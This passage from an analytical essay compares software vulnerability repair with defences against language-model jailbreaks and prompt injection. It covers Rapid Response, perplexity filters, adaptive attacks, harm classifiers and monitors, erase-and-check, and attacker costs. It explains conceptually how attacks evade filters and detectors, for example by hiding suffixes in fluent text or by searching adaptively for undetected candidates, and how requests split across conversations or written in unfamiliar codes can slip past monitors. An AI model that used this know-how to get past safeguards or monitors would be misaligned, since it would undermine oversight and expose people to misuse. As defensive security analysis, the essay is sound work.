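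Memory-safe languages do something similar for overflows. In Rust, a program that tries to write a 65th byte into a 64-byte space stops with an error, even if the programmer forgot the length check. Google has written much of its new Android code in Rust, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The industry norm is about 70 percent.

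The density of flaws is better evidence than a falling share, which could result from other kinds of flaw becoming more common. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even allowing for chance, the true density of such findings is probably no higher than about 1 per million lines. A more serious limitation is that much of the Rust code is only a few years old, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

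Rust has not completely eliminated this class of flaw. An operating system needs some operations that Rust can't check, and programmers write these in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. Google found only one flaw, an overflow in unsafe code. Android's memory allocator would have made the overflow unexploitable, because the allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with pages that a program can't access.

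Google has also switched its Chromium browser to Rust code for reading PNG images and web fonts. The FreeType flaw was in the kind of code that Google replaced, so the change should also prevent undiscovered overflows there.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

An engineer can also try to prove that a program has no defects of a certain kind. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, completed the project in a few weeks, whereas such proofs had previously required years of expert effort.

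The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to part of a library to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. A fuzzer might run 100 million inputs through such a test, whereas a proof covers every input up to a stated size.

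EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 tests and inputs under 64 megabytes. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of an assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Functions that the tests never call may still contain defects, and a library could satisfy the proof while returning a wrong answer without any error. Claude also patched bugs during the work, and it could not prove some tests.

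RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the design in most servers and many personal computers, but it is much less common. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first of its kind. The proof covers the compiled program, so it would hold even if the compiler had bugs.

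Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and its specification, which is the exact statement of what the program should do. Choosing the model and specification is now harder than writing the proof. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one verified cryptographic library, reports that a bug in a lower layer the library relied on made it produce incorrect outputs, although the library had been marketed to users as formally verified.

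### Where no single line is at fault

Not every software vulnerability fits the pattern of the missing length check. The list of weakness classes is also unfinished, since MITRE added CWE-1427 only in November 2024. The gaps do little harm in software, because a length check stops an overflow even if nobody has named that class of mistake. A defender who blocks jailbreaks family by family, however, depends on the list of families.

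Logic bugs are a harder case. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. For example, an online shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The program doesn't crash, so fuzzers and similar tools rarely detect the bug. A tester must first know the rule, much as someone testing a model must first decide which replies count as harmful. Once someone has stated the rule, a programmer can usually find the code that should enforce it.

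When software has a design flaw, every line of code may do what its programmer intended. The original protocol for sending email had no way to check that a message came from the address it gave, so a mail server that followed the protocol would accept a forged sender. Correcting the code on one server could not fix this, so engineers had to add further protocols and persuade the world's mail operators to adopt them.

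With processor side channels, the fault may not be in the software. Researchers disclosed the best-known example, Spectre, in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing how a check will turn out and running the next instructions early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but those instructions may already have loaded data into its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can learn something about that data by timing later reads. A program can therefore contain a correct length check and still leak data from beyond the limit.

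Spectre resembles a jailbreak more closely than an ordinary overflow does. It exploits something that makes processors useful, just as the wizard play exploits a model's ability to write fiction. Engineers have reduced the risk, mostly with some loss of speed, and researchers kept finding related leaks for years. Software exploits therefore don't always come from a removable defect, but the third premise requires only that they often do.

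### Weird machines

The security researcher Thomas Dullien gives a more general account of exploits in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017). A programmer has in mind a simple machine with certain states and moves between them. The program imitates that machine on a real computer, which has vastly more possible states. Most of those correspond to nothing the programmer intended, and Dullien calls them weird states.

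A defect such as the missing length check lets an attacker put the computer into a weird state. The program's instructions, written for normal states, keep running and turn one weird state into another. The attacker's later inputs affect which instructions run and what data they use. In effect, this gives the attacker a new computer, called the weird machine, and an exploit is a program that runs on it.

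One defect can have endlessly many exploits because there is no end to the programs an attacker can write for the weird machine it exposes. Blocking particular exploits therefore achieves little, since the attacker can write a different program for the same machine unless the programmer has removed the way into it.

Dullien also shows that careful design can protect a program even when an attacker reaches a weird state. In the example, a small program stores secrets and returns each one to anyone who supplies its password, and the attacker may change one bit of the program's memory once. The attacker can exploit that change if the program keeps its secrets in a linked list, where each item contains the memory address of the next, but gains almost nothing over guessing passwords if the secrets sit side by side in an array. Dullien's theory deals mainly with memory corruption and leaves out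 side channels and flaws in a program's intended design.

Dullien's definition of a weird machine is hard to apply to a jailbroken model, even though the attacker does steer a general-purpose system with carefully chosen input. The definition requires an intended machine, and nobody has written one down for a language model. Developers only give it examples of what they want. The network also performs the same kinds of calculation whether it refuses or complies, so engineers have no clear boundary between normal and weird states to guard. Activations in which an attack has suppressed refusal might count as weird states, but refusal is also inactive, as it should be, for many harmless requests.

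### What would count as a defect in a trained model

The code that runs a language model usually works correctly during a jailbreak. It multiplies the right numbers and picks tokens as its programmers intended, so anyone looking for the defect has to look outside that code.

The weights determine what the model does, so they are the obvious place to look for a defect. But a modern model has billions of weights, and no programmer designed any particular one to recognise harmful requests. Research on refusal directions has not found a faulty component among them.

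A gap in the training data is more like a missing check. If a model's safety examples include none in a certain cipher, a developer can identify the gap and add some. But the new examples only make refusal more likely, whereas the length check rejects every name over 64 bytes. A model trained on a thousand ciphered examples may still answer a ciphered request if its wording or cipher is slightly different from those in the examples.

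Some jailbreaks exploit an ordinary defect in the software around the model. For example, the Gandalf filter misses a password spelled backwards. Fixing the filter would stop only the attacks that depend on that mistake, and the model would be as likely as before to reveal the password in other ways.

A deeper difficulty is that a defect can only be defined against a standard of correct behaviour. A computer can check whether a program obeys "never write past byte 64", but whether a model obeys "never help with a harmful request" depends on what the words mean and what the user will do with the answer. Even the best automated judge in the PAIR experiments sometimes disagreed with human experts. Without an exact standard, nobody can write the specification needed for a proof like those for the 123 libraries.

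### Prompt injection and its weakness class

Prompt injection is closer to ordinary software vulnerabilities than jailbreaking is, because it breaks a rule about who may give instructions. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to check whether a CV meets an employer's requirements. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction when it should have treated the whole CV as data.

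SQL injection, cross-site scripting (an attack that plants code in a web page) and many buffer overflows involve confusing data with instructions. Engineers can keep the two separate in those cases because the computer handles them differently. With a language model, developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but David C argues that these methods only impose the distinction on a system that does not have it.

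David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix such a program. David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", however, and thinks its developers can reduce the risk and the damage but not remove the weakness. This judgement is about current models and doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data.

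Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop jailbreaks. The applicant had no right to instruct the recruiter's model, but someone chatting with a model is allowed to instruct it, and a jailbreaker uses that permission to ask for something the developers trained the model to refuse. A language-model equivalent of the parameterised query would keep the CV from acting as an instruction, but it would still pass a user's harmful request to the model as a legitimate instruction.

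MITRE's weakness class *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts so that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's directions. MITRE treats this as a kind of command injection and notes that jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

MITRE's two worked examples differ in how well a programmer can fix them. In the first, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a poem to one of the entry numbers. The programmer can fix this with a pattern that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits. This fix is as good as the length check because the application never needed free text.

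In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret in its instructions, much like Gandalf, and a user persuades it to reveal the secret. MITRE's suggested code adds an instruction not to reveal it. But MITRE says developers can't confirm that this has worked without thorough testing and continued monitoring, because a model's replies vary. MITRE also suggests changing the design to keep the secret out of the instructions, which would remove the problem.

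These examples help explain how MITRE can rate cleaning up user input as a highly effective defence while David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. MITRE's rating is reasonable when the input is an entry number, but most people use language models because the models accept ordinary language.

By August 2026, GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One was in an Amazon tool that lets an AI agent run commands. In versions before 0.8.0, a prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for the user's consent. A programmer can fix a consent step in code even if the model remains as vulnerable to prompt injection as before. A CVE entry for prompt injection therefore doesn't imply that the model has a defect that can be fixed.

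### Comparing the repairs

The table compares an ordinary defect with a side channel and a jailbreak. It includes the side channel to show how far a software vulnerability can depart from the simple case of a defect in code.

| | Missing length check | Spectre-type side channel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | A few lines of code | The processor's way of saving time, combined with correct code | No known single place; training data, training aims and weights may all contribute |
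| Repair | Add the check, or use a language that supplies it | Change processors, operating systems and compilers | Train the model further, or add filters around it |
| Check of the repair | Rerun the crashing inputs; sometimes prove the result for all inputs up to a certain size | Test for known leaks | Sample replies to many test prompts |
| Side effects | Usually confined to the code that changed | Slower programs | May alter replies to unrelated requests |

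Ordinary defects differ most from jailbreaks in how developers check a repair. An overlong name that crashed the program should fail harmlessly every time after the repair, so a developer can keep it as a permanent test. Such tests matter because old defects can return. The developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally restored it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. With a language model, one refusal proves little because the next reply to the same prompt may be different. MITRE advises running each test several times and testing again whenever the weights change.

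Software repairs can also have bad side effects. Google's second attempt to fix a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine introduced another vulnerability. Still, a reviewer can read the changed lines and reason about what they affect. Larger changes, such as switching from C++ to Rust, can even make developers' work easier. Vander Stoep reports that Google's engineers undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++. But a training run may change every weight in a model, and nobody can read the result line by line. A developer who trains a model to refuse more harmful requests has to test whether it has also started refusing harmless ones.

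## What defending family by family achieves against automated attacks

When developers discover a jailbreak, they usually collect or generate similar examples and train the model, or a filter in front of it, to reject them. In experiments, this defense blocks some attacks beyond those examples, which it must do to be of much use against a program that can write thousands more. But it doesn't block quite different kinds of attack well enough to remove most of the need for a complete list of families. The measured results also depend a good deal on which attacks the researchers hold back for testing.

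### How far training reaches

Suppose the developers of Gandalf, the password game, train a filter on a hundred requests for the password with dashes between the letters. The filter might learn to block only those hundred texts, all requests for dashes, all disguised spellings, or any attempt to get the password. The developers could use new requests for dashes to test whether it blocks more than the hundred texts, and requests for the password backwards to test whether it blocks more of the encoding family. To test it beyond that family, they would need something like the wizard play, which shares only its aim with the training examples.

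Researchers test whether a defence works against unfamiliar families of attack by holding out one family at a time. With four families, they train the defence four times, each time on three of them, and test it on the fourth. The held-out family must also stay out of the data used for tuning, or the researchers may choose settings that happen to suit it. If a defence stops 98 percent of role-play attacks when its training includes role-play and 60 percent when it doesn't, 38 percentage points of its protection against those attacks depend on training on that family.

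The result also depends on how the taxonomy groups attacks. Suppose a filter trained on attacks that use dashes also stops attacks that use reversed spellings. It will seem to have generalised to a new family if the annotator put the two in separate families, but not if a broader label covers both.

### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a developer could block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They ran six attack strategies, including PAIR and an encoding attack, against three models, each with a separate input filter. In the hardest version, the defender saw only one successful attack per strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example with different harmful requests, and the defender trained the filter on these imitations and ordinary user queries.

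The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6 percent on average, so roughly 4 of every 1,000 attacks that used to work still did. For variants of those strategies that the defender had not seen, it fell by 93.6 percent, leaving roughly 64 of every 1,000.

Peng and colleagues describe the variants as out-of-distribution, but each one came from a strategy the defender had already seen. For example, the encoding variant used a different code, and the PAIR variant added some translation and misspelling to the prompts. The 93.6 percent therefore measures coverage within known strategies and of some new combinations, but not how well the defense would handle a seventh strategy.

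Peng and colleagues also had a language model write pattern-matching rules to catch the observed attacks. With one example per strategy, these rules cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants than the trained filter did. This is consistent with the rules matching wording that the attacks did not need.

Without the imitations, attacks on the trained filter succeeded about 12 percent of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3 percent when the defender had 1,000 imitations per strategy. The filter wrongly refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before. The true increase may be a little larger, because the queries used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection, WildChat.

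The method also works only if someone notices the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful reply after the model has sent it. They also warn that an attacker who knows how the defence adapts might design attacks around it.

### Newer tests on unseen families

Later defences have done well on families that were missing from their training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects a few of a model's attention heads and scales their output up or down. The paper trains this defence on its three kinds of harmful example together, then on each kind alone. The table gives the results in percent.

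| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| GCG attacks | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| All three | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

Training on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, worked about as well as training on all three. If most of these attacks weaken a common refusal signal, as the research on refusal directions suggests, then strengthening that signal should help against attacks nobody has listed. But the defence can do badly on one family even when its average is good. The over-refusal rate was presumably measured on harder harmless prompts than the third column, perhaps ones that merely sound dangerous, and wrongly refusing a tenth of those is a substantial drawback.

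*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result for a detector called AdvGuard. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But these attacks all try to extract an application's hidden instructions, much as Gandalf's players try to extract the password. A detector could do well by learning what such requests have in common, however they are worded. Jailbreaks can ask for anything from a weapon design to a defamatory article, so a detector can't recognize them in the same way.

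The tests produced no false alarms, but each included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block about 3,000 of them.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) treats attacks as combinations of basic operations, and trains a model to reason about those operations and explore new ones. The protection extended to combinations outside the training set, but the gain was smaller for operations drawn from PAIR. The paper suggests that similarity of meaning may matter more for generalisation than similarity of structure. That would weaken this kind of defence, because an attacker model can use the same trick in many settings that have little in common.

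### Filters for improbable text

A filter for improbable text shows what can happen when a defender closes a family almost completely. The filter uses a language model to measure a prompt's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. At 1 in 20,000, the perplexity is 20,000, and the filter rejects the prompt.

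Ordinary text can mask a suffix from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. A 40-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 20,000, has an overall perplexity of only about 200. A filter therefore does better if it also checks short stretches of the prompt separately.

One filter of this kind covers nearly all of the 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, since almost all are gibberish, but it does not stop fluent attacks. Peng and colleagues list several techniques that find fluent jailbreaks and can bypass such filters, including genetic algorithms, some gradient searches and PAIR.

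Suppose a tester has a log of 100 successful attacks, 60 unreadable and 40 fluent. The filter stops all 60 unreadable ones, so it cuts successful attacks on this log by 60 percent. But an attacker who knows about the filter will search for new attacks that pass it. PAIR and TAP can run unchanged because their prompts are already fluent, and a gradient search can penalize candidates for improbable text. The attacker's next 100 successes will all be fluent. If they take no longer to find than the first 100, the filter has changed which attacks the search returns but provided very little protection.

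The filter may still be worth having. It blocks the easiest gradient attacks, and a gradient search restricted to fluent text has far fewer candidates, which probably makes it slower. But the filter may also reject harmless text that is hard to predict, such as computer logs or writing in a rare language.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that a person designs, or a program searches for, to get past a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and later adaptive evaluations, including UK AI Security Institute work from February 2026, found that such attacks could bypass defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks.

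A common way of scoring detectors helps explain why. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's activations, and measures how often an attack both succeeds and escapes detection:

evasion rate = ASR × (1 − TPR)

ASR is the attack success rate, and TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches. If 40 percent of attacks succeed and the detector catches 95 percent, the evasion rate is 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 percent. When researchers measure TPR over all attacks, this multiplication is valid only if the detector catches successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones.

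An adaptive search looks for exceptions to that rule. Out of 1,000 candidates, the figures above would leave 20 that both succeed and go undetected. On a fixed test, those 20 are a small share. But a search that scores candidates on both success and evading detection keeps the 20, discards the other 980 and starts its next round from them, so the 2 percent rate soon no longer describes the attacks the defence faces. The paper's tests include a version of GCG adapted to the defence.

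### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 uses a fixed set of known attacks. Across eight open-weight models and eleven scored attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent with one. Maple and colleagues call this increase of 7.57 percentage points a resilience gap.

Model size seems to account for much of it. All eight models faced the same benchmark. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, and the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of the five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. These models may have been robust, they may have failed to understand the attacks, or the automated evaluator may have missed harm in disguised replies. The data don't separate these explanations.

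The attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies most on topics where models were safest to begin with. The rate rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crime but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent for sexual content. It also varied by type of attack. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7 percent of the time, and prompts that wrapped the request in a set format did so 32.8 percent of the time. Encoding, direct overrides and small changes of wording had rates of only 12.0 to 14.9 percent, barely above the rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues caution that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests.

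All of these figures depend on an evaluator that makes many mistakes. On replies that people had labelled, it judged 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones safe and 37.9 percent of the safe ones unsafe. At that second rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of the benchmark's replies even if every reply were safe, but it flagged only 18.65 percent. It must therefore have wrongly flagged safe replies much less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the headline figures.

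The labels themselves have limits. Nine reviewers agreed well on whether each of 40 replies was unsafe, but one person labelled the remaining 819.

Maple and colleagues also could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. They blame differing definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that their inventors had tuned to one model. The attacks should have had some advantage, because Maple and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in trials on three models, one of which was later among the eight they scored.

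### What a score on known families can show

A high rate of unsafe replies on a benchmark like this is good evidence of a weakness, subject to the evaluator's errors, because the attacks are public and anyone could try them. A low rate shows only that the model resists these attacks with these settings. The MLCommons test runs each attack for a single turn without revision, so a low rate doesn't show how the model would respond to TAP, which generates its next prompt based on the last refusal.

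Judging only one reply per prompt can also mislead. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared ten replies to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave at least one reply the lowest possible harm score and at least one the highest.

Fixed test sets work well for regression testing, which checks that an old weakness has not returned. OpenAI uses such tests alongside searches for new jailbreaks. It reports that on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations it chose, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but an outsider would need to know which attack families the training covered to estimate how much of it would carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

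Attack scores should also be reported with scores on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect result on any jailbreak benchmark. For this reason, Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety and resilience scores together with measures of capability.

### Classifiers that look for harmful content

Some defences look for harmful content instead of known families of attack. No matter how an attacker disguises a request for a weapon design, the reply is useful to them only if it contains the design. A classifier that recognises the design can therefore block it without knowing how the attacker got it.

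The security company NeuralTrust describes how OpenAI built this into GPT-5.6. Classifiers monitor the activations of two of the models as they generate text. If the pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to continue. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for cyber or biological topics, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the flagged reply breaks the rules.

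The two stages help limit wrongful refusals. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the fast classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 5,000 harmless requests, more than fifty for every harmful one it caught. If the slower model cleared 95 percent of those, about 250 would remain. The slower model could reason at length because it would receive only about 5,100 of the million requests.

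Even an accurate classifier has to allow or block requests that are sometimes legitimate, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for trusted defenders, and GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

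The classifier can fail to interpret the text it checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 review of two years of testing, points out that a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot follow. An attacker could also spread a request over several conversations so that no single reply looks harmful. OpenAI says it has improved Astra's safeguards against this.

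These defences replace a list of attacks with a list of harms. OpenAI's list includes biological and cyber misuse, and a classifier trained to recognise those will do little about fraud or harassment. A list of harms is easier to keep complete in one respect, because developers can choose which harms to prohibit but not which attacks people try. It still leaves gaps, however. In one comparison, experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed much more time to jailbreak a model for biological misuse than for other harms.

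Changes between versions can be just as uneven. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other domain tested, the search found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

### Training against simulated jailbreaks

Many prompts may lead to similar activations inside the model, so a developer can also try to defend against those activations instead of individual prompts. Yu, Do and colleagues, for example, trained models to refuse while their refusal signal was suppressed. *Steering Beyond the Support* extends this idea to a wider range of internal changes and uses no jailbreaks in training.

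The method alternates between two steps. The first shifts the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses in various directions, to imitate what a jailbreak might do to them. It learns these directions without labelled attacks. The second step trains a small component to move the shifted activations back to where the model refuses, while leaving those of harmless requests unchanged. As the component improves, the first step has to find new directions that get around it.

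Across three models and six established families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5 percent. As training went on, the simulated states also covered more of the region that real jailbreaks occupy. This growing coverage is better evidence than the success rates alone, because it suggests why the defence works on attacks it was not trained on.

The defence no longer relies on a list of attack families, but it still protects only against the kinds of internal change that the simulation produces. An attack that changes activations in some other way could escape it. The discovery of several independent refusal directions makes this a reasonable worry, and testing on six established families does little to rule it out. The researchers report that the defence left harmless requests largely unaffected. However, the 10 to 11 percent over-refusal rate of *AttentionSwitch* shows that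 a defence acting inside the model can still wrongly refuse borderline requests, even when it lets ordinary ones through.

### Guarantees for short suffixes

A defender can prove a guarantee against one narrow kind of attack, in which the attacker adds up to d tokens after a harmful request but leaves the request itself intact, as GCG does. The erase-and-check method runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

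The version with only the attacker's tokens removed is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the method also rejects it with any suffix of up to d tokens, however the attacker found the suffix. The proof covers all 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, including fluent ones. If the filter misses 5 percent of plain harmful requests, the method can guarantee protection for only the other 95 percent.

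Wrongful refusals are the main cost. A harmless prompt now has to pass d + 1 checks. If each check had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm and d were 20, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995^21 ≈ 10 percent

In practice the versions of a prompt are similar, so their errors tend to coincide and the true figure would probably be lower. It still grows with d, and so does the computing time.

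The guarantee also shrinks quickly when the attacker has more freedom. If the 20 tokens could be scattered anywhere in a 60-token prompt, the defender would need to check about 4 × 10^15 ways of removing them. And if an attacker model rewrites the whole request as a play, erasing tokens can't recover the original request. Erase-and-check offers a certainty that the other defences lack, but only against one family of attacks, and attackers can easily switch to another.

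### Raising the attacker's costs

A defender may reply that the defenses don't have to be complete, because most people will give up if a jailbreak takes long enough to find. NIST's account of Vassilev's theorem describes much the same aim.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures give this reply some support. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, in every system they examined, but the effort required varied greatly. For biological misuse, they compared two systems released six months apart. The first took an expert about 10 minutes to jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

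Repairing known families helps most against attackers who copy attacks rather than invent them. An attacker who can only reuse published prompts would have succeeded against the first system and failed against the second. The institute also credits new safety training and real-time monitoring for the improvement, and it found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

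The time an expert tester needs is an imperfect measure of the time an attacker would need. In some of its work with the institute, OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and access to its safety monitors' reasoning, and let them switch off some protections. An outsider without such access would probably need longer, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But only one person has to find a universal jailbreak. If that person spends 7 hours finding it and shares it with 1,000 others, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user.

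How long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it takes to find. One that takes 7 hours to find and works for 30 days requires 14 minutes of search per day of use. If the developer blocks it after one day, that figure rises to 7 hours. A quick repair that also covers close variants, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, can therefore be valuable even though attackers will find another family.

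OpenAI reports a process like this for GPT-5.6, in which staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, correct for it and test again. The company also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before release. At a dollar or two per GPU-hour, the searches would cost around a million dollars, so defenders' costs rise too.

Peng and colleagues note that rapid repair suits cases where each failure is fairly minor, or where an attacker needs many exchanges with the model to cause harm. It is a poor fit when a single answer could be catastrophic, because the repair would come after the damage.

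Attackers can also choose another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested whether four leading models could be jailbroken into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. An attacker with access to all four could therefore jailbreak one for under $300, however much the developers of the other two had spent protecting them. Open-weight models may be even cheaper to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can remove their trained refusals at little cost, and a developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running.
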